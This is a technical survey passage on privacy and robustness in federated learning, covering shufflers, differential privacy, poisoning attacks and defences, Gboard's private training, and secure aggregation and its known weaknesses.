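Google has put the aggregation step of federated computation itself into enclaves. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which devices encrypt their data so that only enclaves running approved, publicly inspectable code can process it. In March 2025, Google reported that it had used this approach to discover new words for its Gboard keyboard, another statistical task. The design does not need a shuffler, because an enclave that can keep a permutation secret can also sum the data and add noise once. Adding noise once gives more accurate results than having every client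 add it, but the devices' privacy then depends entirely on the enclave.

Tor, the public mix network that people use for anonymous browsing, is the easiest shuffler to adopt. An operator only needs to set up a web server that clients reach through Tor, and their messages mix with Tor's other traffic. Damie and colleagues warn that Tor is particularly vulnerable to attacks that trace messages by watching the network, and megabytes of updates arriving in every round would stand out.

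The multi-server shufflers for model training are still research prototypes. Camel's three servers ran on a single workstation with simulated network delays, so its tests did not measure how hard it is to find three organisations that will run the servers without colluding.

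## What can malicious clients do behind the shuffler?

A shuffler passes on whatever the clients send, so it hides the sender of a false update as well as it hides honest senders. In the first example, the three hospitals' updates average (6, 3, 1). If hospital B sends (−38, −19, −7) instead of its true update, the average becomes (−6, −3, −1) and the model moves in the opposite direction. This kind of attack is called poisoning. Some attackers want to ruin the model, while others plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally except on inputs with a chosen feature, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan.

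### What the server can still check

If the shuffler permutes whole updates, the server can detect that one of the three is more than three times as long as the others. It can discard that update or shorten any update that exceeds a maximum length, and neither step requires the sender's identity. Damie and colleagues consider such checks trivial when each client sends a single message, because the server can run them on the shuffler's output.

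False updates are harder to detect after parameter-level shuffling, which scatters their values, and a server that receives only a sum has no individual updates to compare. When clients split their values into random pieces, a client that may report at most 10 could split 500 instead, and its pieces would look as random as everyone else's. To prevent this, each client would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden value is within the limit. Damie and colleagues found no published defence against poisoning that works with shuffling protocols, and they list the problem as open.

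### No record of past conduct

Discarding outliers does not stop an attacker whose updates stay close to the honest ones but push slightly in the same direction every round. A record of each client's updates would reveal the pattern, but a server behind a shuffler cannot keep one.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this has a cost. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the updates within each round change places, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the basis of MultiKrum. For some training problems, the error of any such method stays above a constant times

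q · σ² / μ

however many rounds the training lasts. Here q is the fraction of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. Local noise raises this floor because it adds to σ². If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the updates' natural variation, σ² becomes 101 times as large.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that each client keep a running average of its own gradients, called momentum, and send that to the server. Averaging reduces random variation, which makes an attacker's steady push easier to see. Because the clients keep the history, the server doesn't need to know who sent each update.

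Privacy noise complicates the use of momentum as a remedy. If a client adds fresh noise to each running average, the averaging doesn't reduce that noise. If it averages gradients that are already noisy, consecutive updates share most of their noise. With nine tenths of the weight on the past, their noise has a correlation of 0.9, so the server could easily link them. Momentum also requires clients that return round after round, which suits hospitals but not phones. The proof assumes that all clients' data follow the same distribution.

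### Why noise helps the attacker

Suppose 100 clients hold values between 0.7 and 1.3 for one parameter, with an average of 1. If ten of them are malicious but have to stay in this range, they can lower the average only to 0.97. If every honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, about one honest value in seven falls below −10, so the ten malicious clients can each send −10 without standing out. The expected average then drops from 1 to −0.1, which reverses the direction of training for this parameter.

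*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that local DP cannot avoid this weakness. A private message hardly depends on the client's data, so the server has to magnify small differences between messages, and this magnifies false messages too. The table applies this to the yes/no example with 10,000 clients, where every true answer is no but 1,000 malicious clients always send yes.

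| Local privacy level | Yeses received, on average | Server's estimate of true yeses |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ε₀ = 4 | 1,162 | 1,019 |
| ε₀ = 1 | 3,420 | 1,582 |
| ε₀ = 0.1 | 5,275 | 10,508 |

At ε₀ = 0.1, the estimate exceeds the number of clients. The server still cannot be sure that something is wrong, because if the true answer of all 10,000 clients were yes, honest clients would send about 5,250 yeses, give or take 50.

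If m of the n clients are malicious and merely lie about their data, they can shift an average by about m/n. Cheu and colleagues proved that if malicious clients choose their messages freely, they can shift it by about m/(ε₀n) when ε₀ is small, whatever one-round local protocol the server uses. The same holds for averages of gradients with limited length. Once the fraction of malicious clients is comparable to ε₀, the result may be worthless.

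Shuffling reduces this problem when it lets clients add less noise. With 100,000 clients, a local level of 4 gives a shuffled level of about 0.5, and a false yes counts as 1.02 yeses. Without a shuffler, the clients would need a local level of 0.5, and a false yes would count as 2.5 yeses. When the shuffler adds all the noise, as in the protocol of Murakami and colleagues, a false message counts no more than an honest one.

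Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, measured how much malicious clients could damage training with local noise and no shuffler. Two of the 20 clients were malicious. These two estimated the honest clients' models by training on their own data, then calculated what to send so that the average would be a bad model, much as hospital B did above. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 5 to 89 per cent, about as bad as guessing. In the LDP-FL scheme of Sun and colleagues, where a client can send only one of two values per parameter, it rose from 11 to 89 per cent.

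Robust aggregation helped against simple attacks. When 15 per cent of clients were malicious on Fashion-MNIST, MultiKrum kept the error rate of one scheme between 22 and 31 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without an attack. But the same share of attackers pushed the error above 60 per cent by keeping their updates as close to the centre of the honest updates as the nearest honest update was.

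MultiKrum does not use clients' identities, so these results should also apply behind a shuffler that permutes whole updates. However, Wang and colleagues let the adaptive attackers read honest clients' updates in transit, which encryption would normally prevent.

### Comparing signs instead of sizes

*RAIN* tries to combine noise, shuffling and resistance to poisoning. Two servers, run by organisations that must not collude, share the work:

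1. Each client limits its gradient, adds Gaussian noise and keeps only the sign of each parameter, +1 or −1. Sending enormous values should then bring no advantage.
2. The client splits its signs into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server.
3. The servers permute the shares and add random masks that cancel out when the two shares are added. Checksum tags are meant to expose a server that drops or alters a message.
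4. Without revealing any update, the servers compute the proportion of its signs that differ from a reference direction. The reference comes from a trusted public set of about 100 examples.
5. They set a cut-off τ, based on the median distance and the typical spread around it. An update at distance d gets a weight proportional to max(0, τ − d).
6. They combine the weighted signs and use the result to change the model.

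Suppose five updates have distances of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.90 from the reference, and the cut-off is 0.42. The first four get about 43, 29, 21 and 7 per cent of the weight, and the last gets none. A malicious majority does not automatically control the result, because the servers compare updates with the reference as well as with one another.

The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks included false labels, updates designed to evade Krum or the trimmed mean, a backdoor, and false updates scaled to match the size of noisy honest ones. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent when 90 per cent of clients were malicious, while accuracy under the older rules fell below 20 per cent once most clients were malicious. At privacy levels of 5 or less, accuracy remained above 70 per cent and the attack success rate below 40 per cent, though a backdoor that worked in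 even a third of cases would still be dangerous in a diagnostic model.

Without attackers, the reported accuracy on MNIST at ε = 10 was 87.6 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for Camel. Camel's own paper reports 84.83 per cent at the same ε, so the real advantage may be smaller. Each client sent 25 KB per round on MNIST and 76 KB on Fashion-MNIST, and the servers took about a second.

### How far to trust those results

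None of the listed attacks target the distance check, and noise weakens that check. *RAIN* states that noise flips fewer than 15 per cent of signs at ε = 2, assuming that a gradient value is at least twice as large as the biggest change that different data could cause. That assumption cannot hold if the guarantee covers all of a client's data, because different data could turn the value into its negative, a change of twice its size. With the noise the scheme prescribes, at least 40 per cent of signs flip at ε = 2.

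Attackers can then reverse 40 per cent of the signs without looking more suspicious than honest clients. Honest clients' flips fall on different parameters and largely cancel, leaving an average sign of 0.2 in the right direction. The attackers can all reverse the same parameters, so their average sign there is −1. With equal weights, they reverse the overall average on those parameters once they make up more than a sixth of the clients.

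A cruder attack may need only one client. The protocol does not check whether a client's two shares add up to +1 or −1, so a client could submit 1,000 for one parameter and −1,000 for another. These could cancel out in the distance calculation, while the −1,000 outweighed hundreds of honest signs. The threat model excludes this attack because it covers only clients that alter their gradients before adding noise. A real deployment would need the kind of proofs that Damie and colleagues call for.

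The protection against a dishonest server also has a gap. Both servers generate the permutations, the masks and the tag keys from one shared seed. Each server can therefore work out the whole order, although *RAIN* states that neither learns it, and a malicious server could alter a message and compute a valid tag for it. The reported detection rate of 100 per cent does not rule this out. The updates still stay hidden as long as the servers keep their shares apart, so privacy depends more on the secret sharing than on the shuffle. If the servers collude, they can add their shares and see which signs each client sent, and only the local noise protects the client.

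In the MNIST test, all clients held a similar mixture of images, but hospitals may hold very different data. A children's hospital whose honest updates differ from the reference could lose most of its influence. The hospitals would also have to agree on who chooses the 100 public examples.

### Limiting each client to one message

All these defences weaken if one attacker can pose as a large number of clients. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that no method is guaranteed to converge if different clients can be malicious in each round. They suggest registering all participants in advance.

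Protocols with several messages per client are vulnerable even without fake accounts. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting protocol in which clients send "+1" and "−1" messages as noise. One attacker among n clients can add about n false "+1" messages, because the server cannot tell that they came from the same sender.

One defence arranges the clients in a tree and repeats the count for the whole group, each half, each quarter and so on, down to single clients. If a group's count differs too much from the sum of its two halves, the server uses that sum instead. This limits the damage for sums and counts, but only when attackers are few. At the bottom of the tree, each client is alone in its group, so only its own noise protects it.

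If each client should send exactly one message, a single shuffler that knows its clients can enforce the limit. Wang and colleagues object that anonymous channels such as mix networks cannot realistically perform this extra task. An anonymous credential lets the server do the checking instead. One way to build it is with a blind signature:

1. The client proves to an issuer that it is a registered participant, picks a random serial number and disguises it.
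2. The issuer signs the disguised number, once per client and round.
3. The client removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a serial number that the issuer has never seen.
4. The client encrypts the serial number and signature together with its update. The server accepts each serial number only once.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 55, and a signature is valid if its cube leaves the serial number as the remainder. The client chooses 7 as its serial number and disguises it by multiplying by 3³, which gives 189, or a remainder of 24. The issuer uses its secret key to find 29, whose cube also leaves 24. The client then removes the factor of 3 to get 28, because 3 × 28 leaves 29. Anyone can check that 28³ leaves 7, but the issuer saw only 24 and 29. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

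Clients do not have to trust the issuer to keep their updates anonymous, as long as it uses the same key for everyone. A separate key for hospital A would identify A's update, so the clients need to compare the public keys they received. They should also collect their credentials well before the round, or the timing could link them to their updates.

Everyone has to trust the issuer to decide who counts as a client. A dishonest issuer could sign thousands of serial numbers for an attacker, or help the server surround one honest client with fake ones. The company that trains the model is therefore a poor choice of issuer. A health authority could issue credentials to hospitals from an existing register. For phones, the issuer would probably have to rely on device makers or account providers. An attacker who buys real phones or accounts would still get one credential for each.

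A credential limits how many updates a client sends but does not restrict their content. With simple blind signatures, the server also cannot ban a client that sends a false update, because the issuer does not know which client the update's serial number belongs to and will sign a new one for that client in the next round.

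## How does shuffling compare with adding noise alone?

Without a shuffler, clients can choose local DP, which requires no trust in anyone, or central DP, which requires a trusted server. A shuffler is worth using only if it gives a more accurate model than local DP and requires less trust than central DP. A fair comparison of accuracy requires the same overall ε for all three.

### The gap for an average

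Suppose each of n clients holds a number between 0 and 1, and the server wants the average. Changing one client's number changes the sum by at most 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that hides a change of this size at the chosen ε.

A trusted server adds one draw of this noise to the sum. Dividing by n to get the average also divides the noise, which leaves an error of σ/n. With local DP, each client adds its own draw, and the noise in the sum grows to σ√n, as in the earlier example with 100 updates. This leaves an error of σ/√n in the average. The ratio between the two errors is

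(σ/√n) / (σ/n) = √n

With 10,000 clients, the error is 100 times as large with local noise as with noise added by a trusted server. Laplace noise has a standard deviation σ of √2/ε, so at ε = 1 the typical error is 0.014 with local noise and 0.00014 with a trusted server. A typical error of 0.001 requires about 1,400 clients with a trusted server and two million with local noise.

No method of adding local noise can close this gap. *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model* (Cheu, 2022) cites proofs that every local protocol for counting yes/no answers has an error of at least order √n/ε. Shuffling avoids this limit. The table shows the typical error in such a count at an overall ε of 1. The figures for shuffling use δ = 10⁻⁶ and assume that all the other clients have the same true answer, which is the hardest case for privacy.

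| Clients | Local noise only | Local noise and a shuffler | Trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 960 | 6 | 1.4 |

In large groups, about 34 false answers in total are enough to hide any one client, whether they come from 10,000 clients or a million, so the error stops growing with the number of clients. In a group of ten, shuffling has no benefit. Part of the remaining gap between shuffling and a trusted server comes from the type of noise. With Gaussian noise, the usual choice in model training, a trusted server would have an error of about 4.2 at the same ε and δ.

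Shuffling is slightly less effective if clients can hold any number between 0 and 1. Balle and colleagues proved that in this case, with one message per client, the mean squared error of the sum must grow at least as fast as n^(1/3), where n is the number of clients. The typical error grows as n^(1/6), or about tenfold for every millionfold increase in clients. Protocols that send several messages per client can avoid this growth.

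### How accurate can shuffling be for long updates?

For model updates, the gap is much larger when each client sends only one message. Cheu describes a result that limits how little noise each client can add. If a protocol with one message from each of n clients achieves privacy level ε after shuffling, each message must by itself satisfy local DP at a level of at most ε + ln n, with the same δ. With 10,000 clients and ε = 1, the maximum local level is 10.2.

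A level of 10.2 hardly restricts a yes/no answer, since a client needs to lie only about once in 27,000 times. But ignoring δ, a message at that level can convey only about 15 bits of information about the client's data, a tiny fraction of the 32 million bits in an update with a million 32-bit parameters. Increasing the number of clients to a million raises the limit only to about 21 bits. Each client's noise therefore barely shrinks as the group grows, and the noise in the average falls roughly as 1/√n, as it does without a shuffler. With a trusted server, it falls as 1/n.

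Sending several messages removes this limit. In *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning*, each client writes the parameters it sends in binary, randomises every bit separately and sends each bit through a separate shuffler. An error in the first bit changes a value by half its range and an error in the second by a quarter, so earlier bits get more of the privacy budget and less noise. Each bit's share is about 1.6 times the next bit's. Girgis and Diggavi prove that the error of the resulting average is of the lowest possible order.

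Over a whole training run, a shuffler may still give less accurate results than a trusted server. Cheu compares known results for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For a million clients, a million parameters and ε = 1, the formulas give an extra error of about 0.001 with a trusted server. With a shuffler, it is about 0.004 if the error changes smoothly with the parameters and 0.01 if it does not. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and better shuffle protocols could reduce the shuffler's error. They are only a rough guide to training neural networks, which is not a convex problem.

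### What experiments have measured

A direct test would train the same model in all three ways, with the same ε covering the same unit over the same number of rounds. Published experiments tend to make only part of this comparison. *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities* (2025) compares all three, but it does so for estimates of how densely users' data cluster around a given point, without federated training.

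*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) compares training with local and central noise, without a shuffler. Both lost little accuracy on moderately difficult tasks, but local noise reduced accuracy noticeably more on CIFAR-100. With local noise, accuracy could fall when a larger share of clients took part in each round. The paper attributes this to the larger total amount of noise, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because adding clients increases the useful part of the sum faster than the noise. A likelier reason is that clients have to spread their privacy budget over more rounds. A client that joins twice as many rounds may need twice as much noise in each, while averaging over twice as many clients reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

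Xu and colleagues compared Camel, their three-server shuffler, with another shuffling scheme, so the comparison doesn't show how close Camel comes to a trusted server. They note that one earlier scheme with only local noise needed a local privacy level of 20 billion to train a satisfactory model, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

Readers also have to check what each ε covers and whether it is local or central. Camel's ε covers one record, so an ε of 10 could become 6,000 for everything held by a client with 600 records. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that, with the same noise and the same limit on each update, a local level of ε for each of n clients corresponds to a central level of about ε/√n. With 10,000 clients, one study could report a local ε of 10 and another a central ε of 0.1 for the same noise.

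### How phone keyboards use a trusted server

Google's Gboard keyboard is a well-documented example of central DP in use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trains the small language models that suggest the next word. A round works as follows:

1. At least 6,500 phones compute updates from text their owners have typed.
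2. Each phone shrinks its update if its length exceeds a limit C, a step called clipping. For British English, C was 5.
3. The server adds up the updates and adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is set at 7C.
4. The server divides the result by the number of phones and changes the model.

For British English, each draw of noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 35, or about 0.005 in the average. If each of the 6,500 phones had to add noise with a standard deviation of 35 to its own update, the standard deviation of the noise in the average would be 0.43, or 80 times as large.

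Random sampling could strengthen the privacy guarantee, but the server can't sample phones uniformly because they take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered network. Gboard therefore uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which needs neither secret sampling nor shuffling. It relies on the fact that the model after any round depends on the sum of all the updates so far. With fresh noise in every round, that sum contains 1,000 noise draws after 1,000 rounds, and their total is about 32 times as large as one draw.

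DP-FTRL instead adds one draw of noise to each block of one, two, four, eight rounds and so on. The sum for the first seven rounds combines the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains only three draws. The sum for a thousand rounds contains six. Each update belongs to as many as ten blocks, so each draw has to be √10 times as large to give the same privacy. If each phone takes part once, the total noise is then √6 · √10, or about 8 instead of 32. The noise is called correlated because successive models share many of the same draws.

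A newer version, the BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz) mechanism, improves on this by keeping a few running summaries of past noise and using them to cancel part of it in later rounds. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), its noise after T rounds can be as low as ln(T)/π plus a constant. For 1,000 rounds, the first term is 2.2.

The guarantee also depends on how often a phone takes part, so a timer on each phone makes it wait before contributing again. For Spanish in Spain, lengthening the wait from one day to six increased the minimum gap between a phone's contributions from 313 rounds to 526. This was the main reason ε fell from 8.9 to 5.37. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report that better correlated noise then lowered ε to 3.42, with the same number of phones per round.

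By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. One of the models with the lowest ε, for Brazilian Portuguese, used more than 12,000 phones per round for 2,000 rounds and allowed each phone to take part at most twice. Its ε covers everything a phone contributes during the whole run, whereas Camel's ε of 15.92, after the same number of rounds on MNIST, covers only a single record. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the large number of phones and the centrally added noise probably explain much of why Google's ε is lower.

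The noise did little harm to the suggestions. In live tests of the 2023 models, users picked 0.39 per cent fewer suggestions in US English than with a model trained without DP, and 0.18 per cent more in Brazilian Portuguese. Training the models on public web text first saved about 1,000 rounds of training on private data. Small populations remained a problem. The weakest privacy guarantee for a next-word model in 2023 was for Portuguese in Portugal, where Google estimated that only 830,000 phones were eligible.

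### What the server still sees

Central DP protects users from anyone who examines the finished models, but the server can receive each phone's clipped update without noise and know which phone sent it. The Gboard guarantees assume a semi-honest server. In 2023, Google used secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server for only two of more than 20 models, because doing so made training notably slower. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that authorised engineers may access the model after each round.

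Clients also have to trust the server to add the noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying the server's DP guarantee as an open challenge. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had DP guarantees, but *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) still describes the system as central DP with a trusted server.

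Google has since replaced much of this trust with secure hardware, called trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now trains Gboard models in production. It extends the approach Google had already used to discover new words. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and the server's TEEs do all the training. A key manager releases the decryption keys only to programs in a public log, where outsiders can check whether the programs add the right noise.

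Collecting the data before training begins also lets the system space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. Google reports faster training and better accuracy at lower privacy budgets than with the old system. The design also stops the operator from restarting training at an old round to get a second result with fresh noise. Averaging several such results would gradually remove the noise.

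This system is a strong alternative to a shuffler, but a failure would be more serious because the phones upload the training data itself. An attacker who broke into the TEEs could read what people had typed without having to reconstruct it from an update. The system uses AMD and Intel hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations.

### Trusting some parties but not others

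There are options besides trusting nobody or trusting one server. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs*, represent each party as a point and draw a line between two parties if they trust each other with their data. Each client's privacy guarantee must hold against all the parties it does not trust, even if they pool everything they see. This is central DP if every client is connected only to the same server, and local DP if there are no lines.

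To compute a sum, the parties first choose collectors so that every client is a collector or trusts one. Each client sends its exact value to a collector it trusts. Each collector sums the values it receives, adds one draw of noise with standard deviation σ, and publishes the result. With k collectors, the total contains k draws, so its typical error is σ√k. For 10,000 clients, that is σ with one collector, 10σ with 100, and 100σ if every client is its own collector. The method also works for long updates, so it can train a model.

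A dishonest collector has its clients' exact data. In a more robust version, each client splits its value into random-looking pieces and sends one to each party it trusts, and those parties jointly add noise. They can add enough to protect a client even if a chosen number of the parties it trusts are dishonest.

Ghazi and colleagues calculated the error for nine real networks, including email and social networks. The mean squared error was between 0.2 and 20.7 per cent of its value under local DP, so the typical error was between 5 and 45 per cent of its local value. They tested the robust version on four networks, and in most of them the mean squared error stayed below 60 per cent of the local value even when half of each person's contacts could be dishonest. These figures probably overstate the benefit because they are based on counting every connection as trusted, and few people would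 send their private data to everyone they have emailed.

A shuffler does not fit neatly into such a graph, because clients trust it to hide who sent a message but not to read the contents. The graph does describe hospitals well. Suppose 100,000 patients are divided among ten hospitals. Each patient trusts their own hospital, but the hospitals don't trust one another or the server. Each hospital combines its patients' data and adds noise once. The error in the sum is √10 · σ, or about 3.2σ, compared with σ for a trusted server and 316σ if every patient added noise separately.

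If the guarantee has to cover only single patient records, ten hospitals can add the noise themselves, with an error about three times as large as a trusted server's. Shuffling their ten noisy updates would hardly reduce that error. Splitting each update into many shuffled pieces could reduce it, but only because each hospital would add less noise, too little to protect its patients if the shuffler fails.

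## How does shuffling compare with secure aggregation?

A shuffler that permutes whole updates still sends the server every update, although the server needs only their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents an influential version designed for phones, which often lose their connections mid-round.

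### Masks that cancel out

In the first example, the three hospitals' values for the first weight were 8, −2 and 12, which add up to 18. Suppose they keep only the remainder after dividing by 100 and let 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, so B's −2 becomes 98. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask. A and B choose 37, A and C choose 54, and B and C choose 81. One member of each pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

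| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | + 37 + 54 | 99 |
| B | 98 | − 37 + 81 | 42 |
| C | 12 | − 54 − 81 | 77 |

The server adds 99, 42 and 77 to get 218, which leaves a remainder of 18. The masks have cancelled out, and the server can learn only the sum of the values from the three numbers.

A real update needs a mask for every parameter. Exchanging all those masks would take too much data, so each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed and uses it to generate the same list of masks. To agree on a seed, each client publishes one key and keeps another private. Each client in a pair then combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret seed. The server relays the public keys but cannot compute the seed from them.

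### What happens when a client drops out

Suppose C loses its connection before it sends 77. The server can add 99 and 42 to get a remainder of 41, but C's masks still hide the true sum of 6. The server needs C's private key to remove them.

C has therefore shared its private key among the clients in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing. If any two pieces should be enough to rebuild a secret, the pieces are points on a random line whose value at x = 0 is the secret. To share the number 9, C could pick the line 9 + 30x and hand out its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 39, 69 and 99. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Curves of a higher degree can require more pieces. Here, A and B send their pieces of C's key to the server, which rebuilds the key, works out the masks 54 and 81, and recovers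 the sum of 6.

This repair can expose C's value if C was only slow. When its 77 arrives, the server can add 54 and 81 to it and recover the value, 12. A malicious server could do this deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, and also distributes pieces of that mask's seed. If these private masks are 20, 65 and 9, the hospitals send 19, 7 and 86. If a client drops out, the server can ask the others for pieces of its private key, and otherwise for pieces of its private mask's seed. Honest clients never supply both for the same client. If C's 86 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, removing the shared masks leaves 21, and the private mask of 9 still hides C's value of 12.

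### Whom do the clients have to trust?

Bonawitz and colleagues describe one version of secure aggregation for a semi-honest server and another for a malicious one. The second needs a trusted way to check which public key belongs to which client. Otherwise the server could fake all the clients paired with hospital A, collect every piece of A's secrets and read its update.

A malicious server could also tell some clients that A had dropped out and others that it had not, and so collect both kinds of pieces. To prevent this, the clients sign the list of remaining participants and continue only if enough of them have signed the same list.

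Enough clients must also be honest. If c of the n clients collude with a malicious server, the number t of pieces needed to rebuild a secret has to satisfy

2t > n + c

The sum then includes at least t − c honest clients' updates. If ten hospitals set t = 7, they can tolerate three colluders and three dropouts, and the sum includes at least four honest updates. With t = 10, they could tolerate eight colluders, who would learn only the sum of the two honest updates, but a single dropout would stop the round.

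### Cost and later versions

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, secure aggregation makes each client transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from sending each parameter in 26 bits instead of 16, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take 26 bits. Keys and secret shares add about 11 per cent of the original size.

The server's work is a bigger problem, because each time a client drops out, the server has to regenerate the masks that client shared with every remaining client. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 2 seconds of server time with no dropouts, 62 seconds with 10 per cent of clients dropping out, and 143 seconds with 30 per cent.

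Later protocols reduce this work. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020), each client shares masks with only a small set of neighbours, so its work grows much more slowly than the number of clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding pairwise masks as the main bottleneck and lets the server recover the sum of the remaining clients' masks directly. In Flamingo, clients set up their keys once for the whole training run, and a small group of clients called decryptors handles the unmasking.

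Some recent secure aggregation protocols aim for stronger security. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a scheme that would withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power. Each client has to send every other client a key as long as the update, which ten hospitals could manage but 10,000 phones could not. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a protocol in which the server must commit to the list of public keys so that it cannot later show different clients different keys, though the protocol still assumes an honest setup when clients register.

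Secure aggregation's overhead has limited its adoption. Google used it for only two Gboard models in 2023, and the company's newer system relies on secure hardware.

### A list without names, or only a total

A shuffler would show the server the updates (12, 4, 2), (8, 6, 2) and (−2, −1, −1) without the hospitals' names. Secure aggregation shows it only their sum, (18, 9, 3). The server then has no local models to compare in a source inference attack, and no individual updates to link between rounds.

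Secure aggregation also hides each client's model from the server, so an attacker can submit any false parameters (*SAFELearning*, 2021). Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client could, for example, double its true values undetected. Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the values within a range, but in 2017 a single proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

### What does the sum still reveal?

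A sum without noise gives no DP guarantee. If the server knows B's and C's updates, it can subtract them and read A's. The server usually knows less, and the other clients' updates blur A's to some degree. *ACCESS-FL* (2024) summarises earlier research reporting that the average information leaked about one client falls in proportion to the number of clients and rises with the number of rounds.

But we can learn little from an average about the client who is easiest to recognise. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) gives an example in which the server can still distinguish two possible updates from one client after adding the updates of three others. Someone whose data are unlike everyone else's may therefore get little protection from having their update added to other clients' updates.

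Long updates make this worse. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server could tell from the sum which of two possible updates a client had sent, and found weak privacy even after a single round. To see roughly why, suppose 1,000 clients take part, and hospital A's two possible updates differ in each parameter by a tenth of the typical variation between clients. The sum of the other 999 clients' values varies about 32 times as much as a single client's value, so one parameter reveals almost nothing. Across a million independent parameters, however, the combined difference grows to about 3.2 standard deviations, and the server could guess correctly 94 per cent of the time. Real parameters are not independent, which makes the guess harder, but the other clients' updates are still no substitute for deliberately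 added noise.

The server can also compare sums from different rounds. If A, B and C add up to 18 in one round, and A and B add up to 6 in another, C's value must be 12, provided the values haven't changed. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) extends this to many clients using records of how often each one took part. The attack works best if the server keeps sending out the same model and clients keep using the same data. It doesn't work against hospitals that take part in every round, because the server never sees a sum without them.

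### How can a malicious server isolate one client?

The masks hide each client's update, but the server chooses the model that clients use to compute it. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how a server can use this to defeat secure aggregation without breaking any cryptography. The server sends hospital A the real model and sends every other client a model whose neurons never activate, so the other clients' gradients are all zero. If A's update is (8, 6, 2) and two other clients each send (0, 0, 0), the sum is A's update, and it would be the same with thousands more clients.

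Clients might notice that their gradients are zero, so Pasquini and colleagues also built a less conspicuous version of the attack. The server trains A's model so that two parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a particular record is in the batch. In the other clients' models, it makes the gradients of only those two parameters zero. With batches of up to 128 images, the server could tell with about 99 per cent accuracy whether A had used the record.

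Their most practical defence makes the masks depend on both the model and the seed. If A and B receive different models, A might add 37 while B subtracts 62, so the masks do not cancel and the server cannot read the sum. This needs no extra exchange of messages, but it does not work if clients are meant to train on different models. It also cannot stop a server that sends everyone the same harmful model.

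Shuffling has the same weakness as secure aggregation. If the server sends every hospital except A a model that makes it return zeros, the only nonzero update in the batch is A's. FLAME makes this attack harder by having the shuffler distribute the model, so the server cannot choose which hospital gets which version.

*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients run statistical checks on the model's parameters before training, and concludes that tampered models are then no serious threat to practical systems. These checks are worth running because they take little computation, but they may miss new attacks even if they catch known ones. Clients that receive only part of a model also cannot check the rest, as Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*.

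Suimon and colleagues prevent the server from reading any entry of the summed update if too few clients contributed to it. Each client adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries, and the decryptors reveal the total mask for an entry only if at least a set number of clients contributed to it. If the server overstates the number of contributors, it gets a total that does not match the real masks. The server still learns which of each client's entries are non-zero, and the method is not meant to prevent it from inferring general properties of the data.

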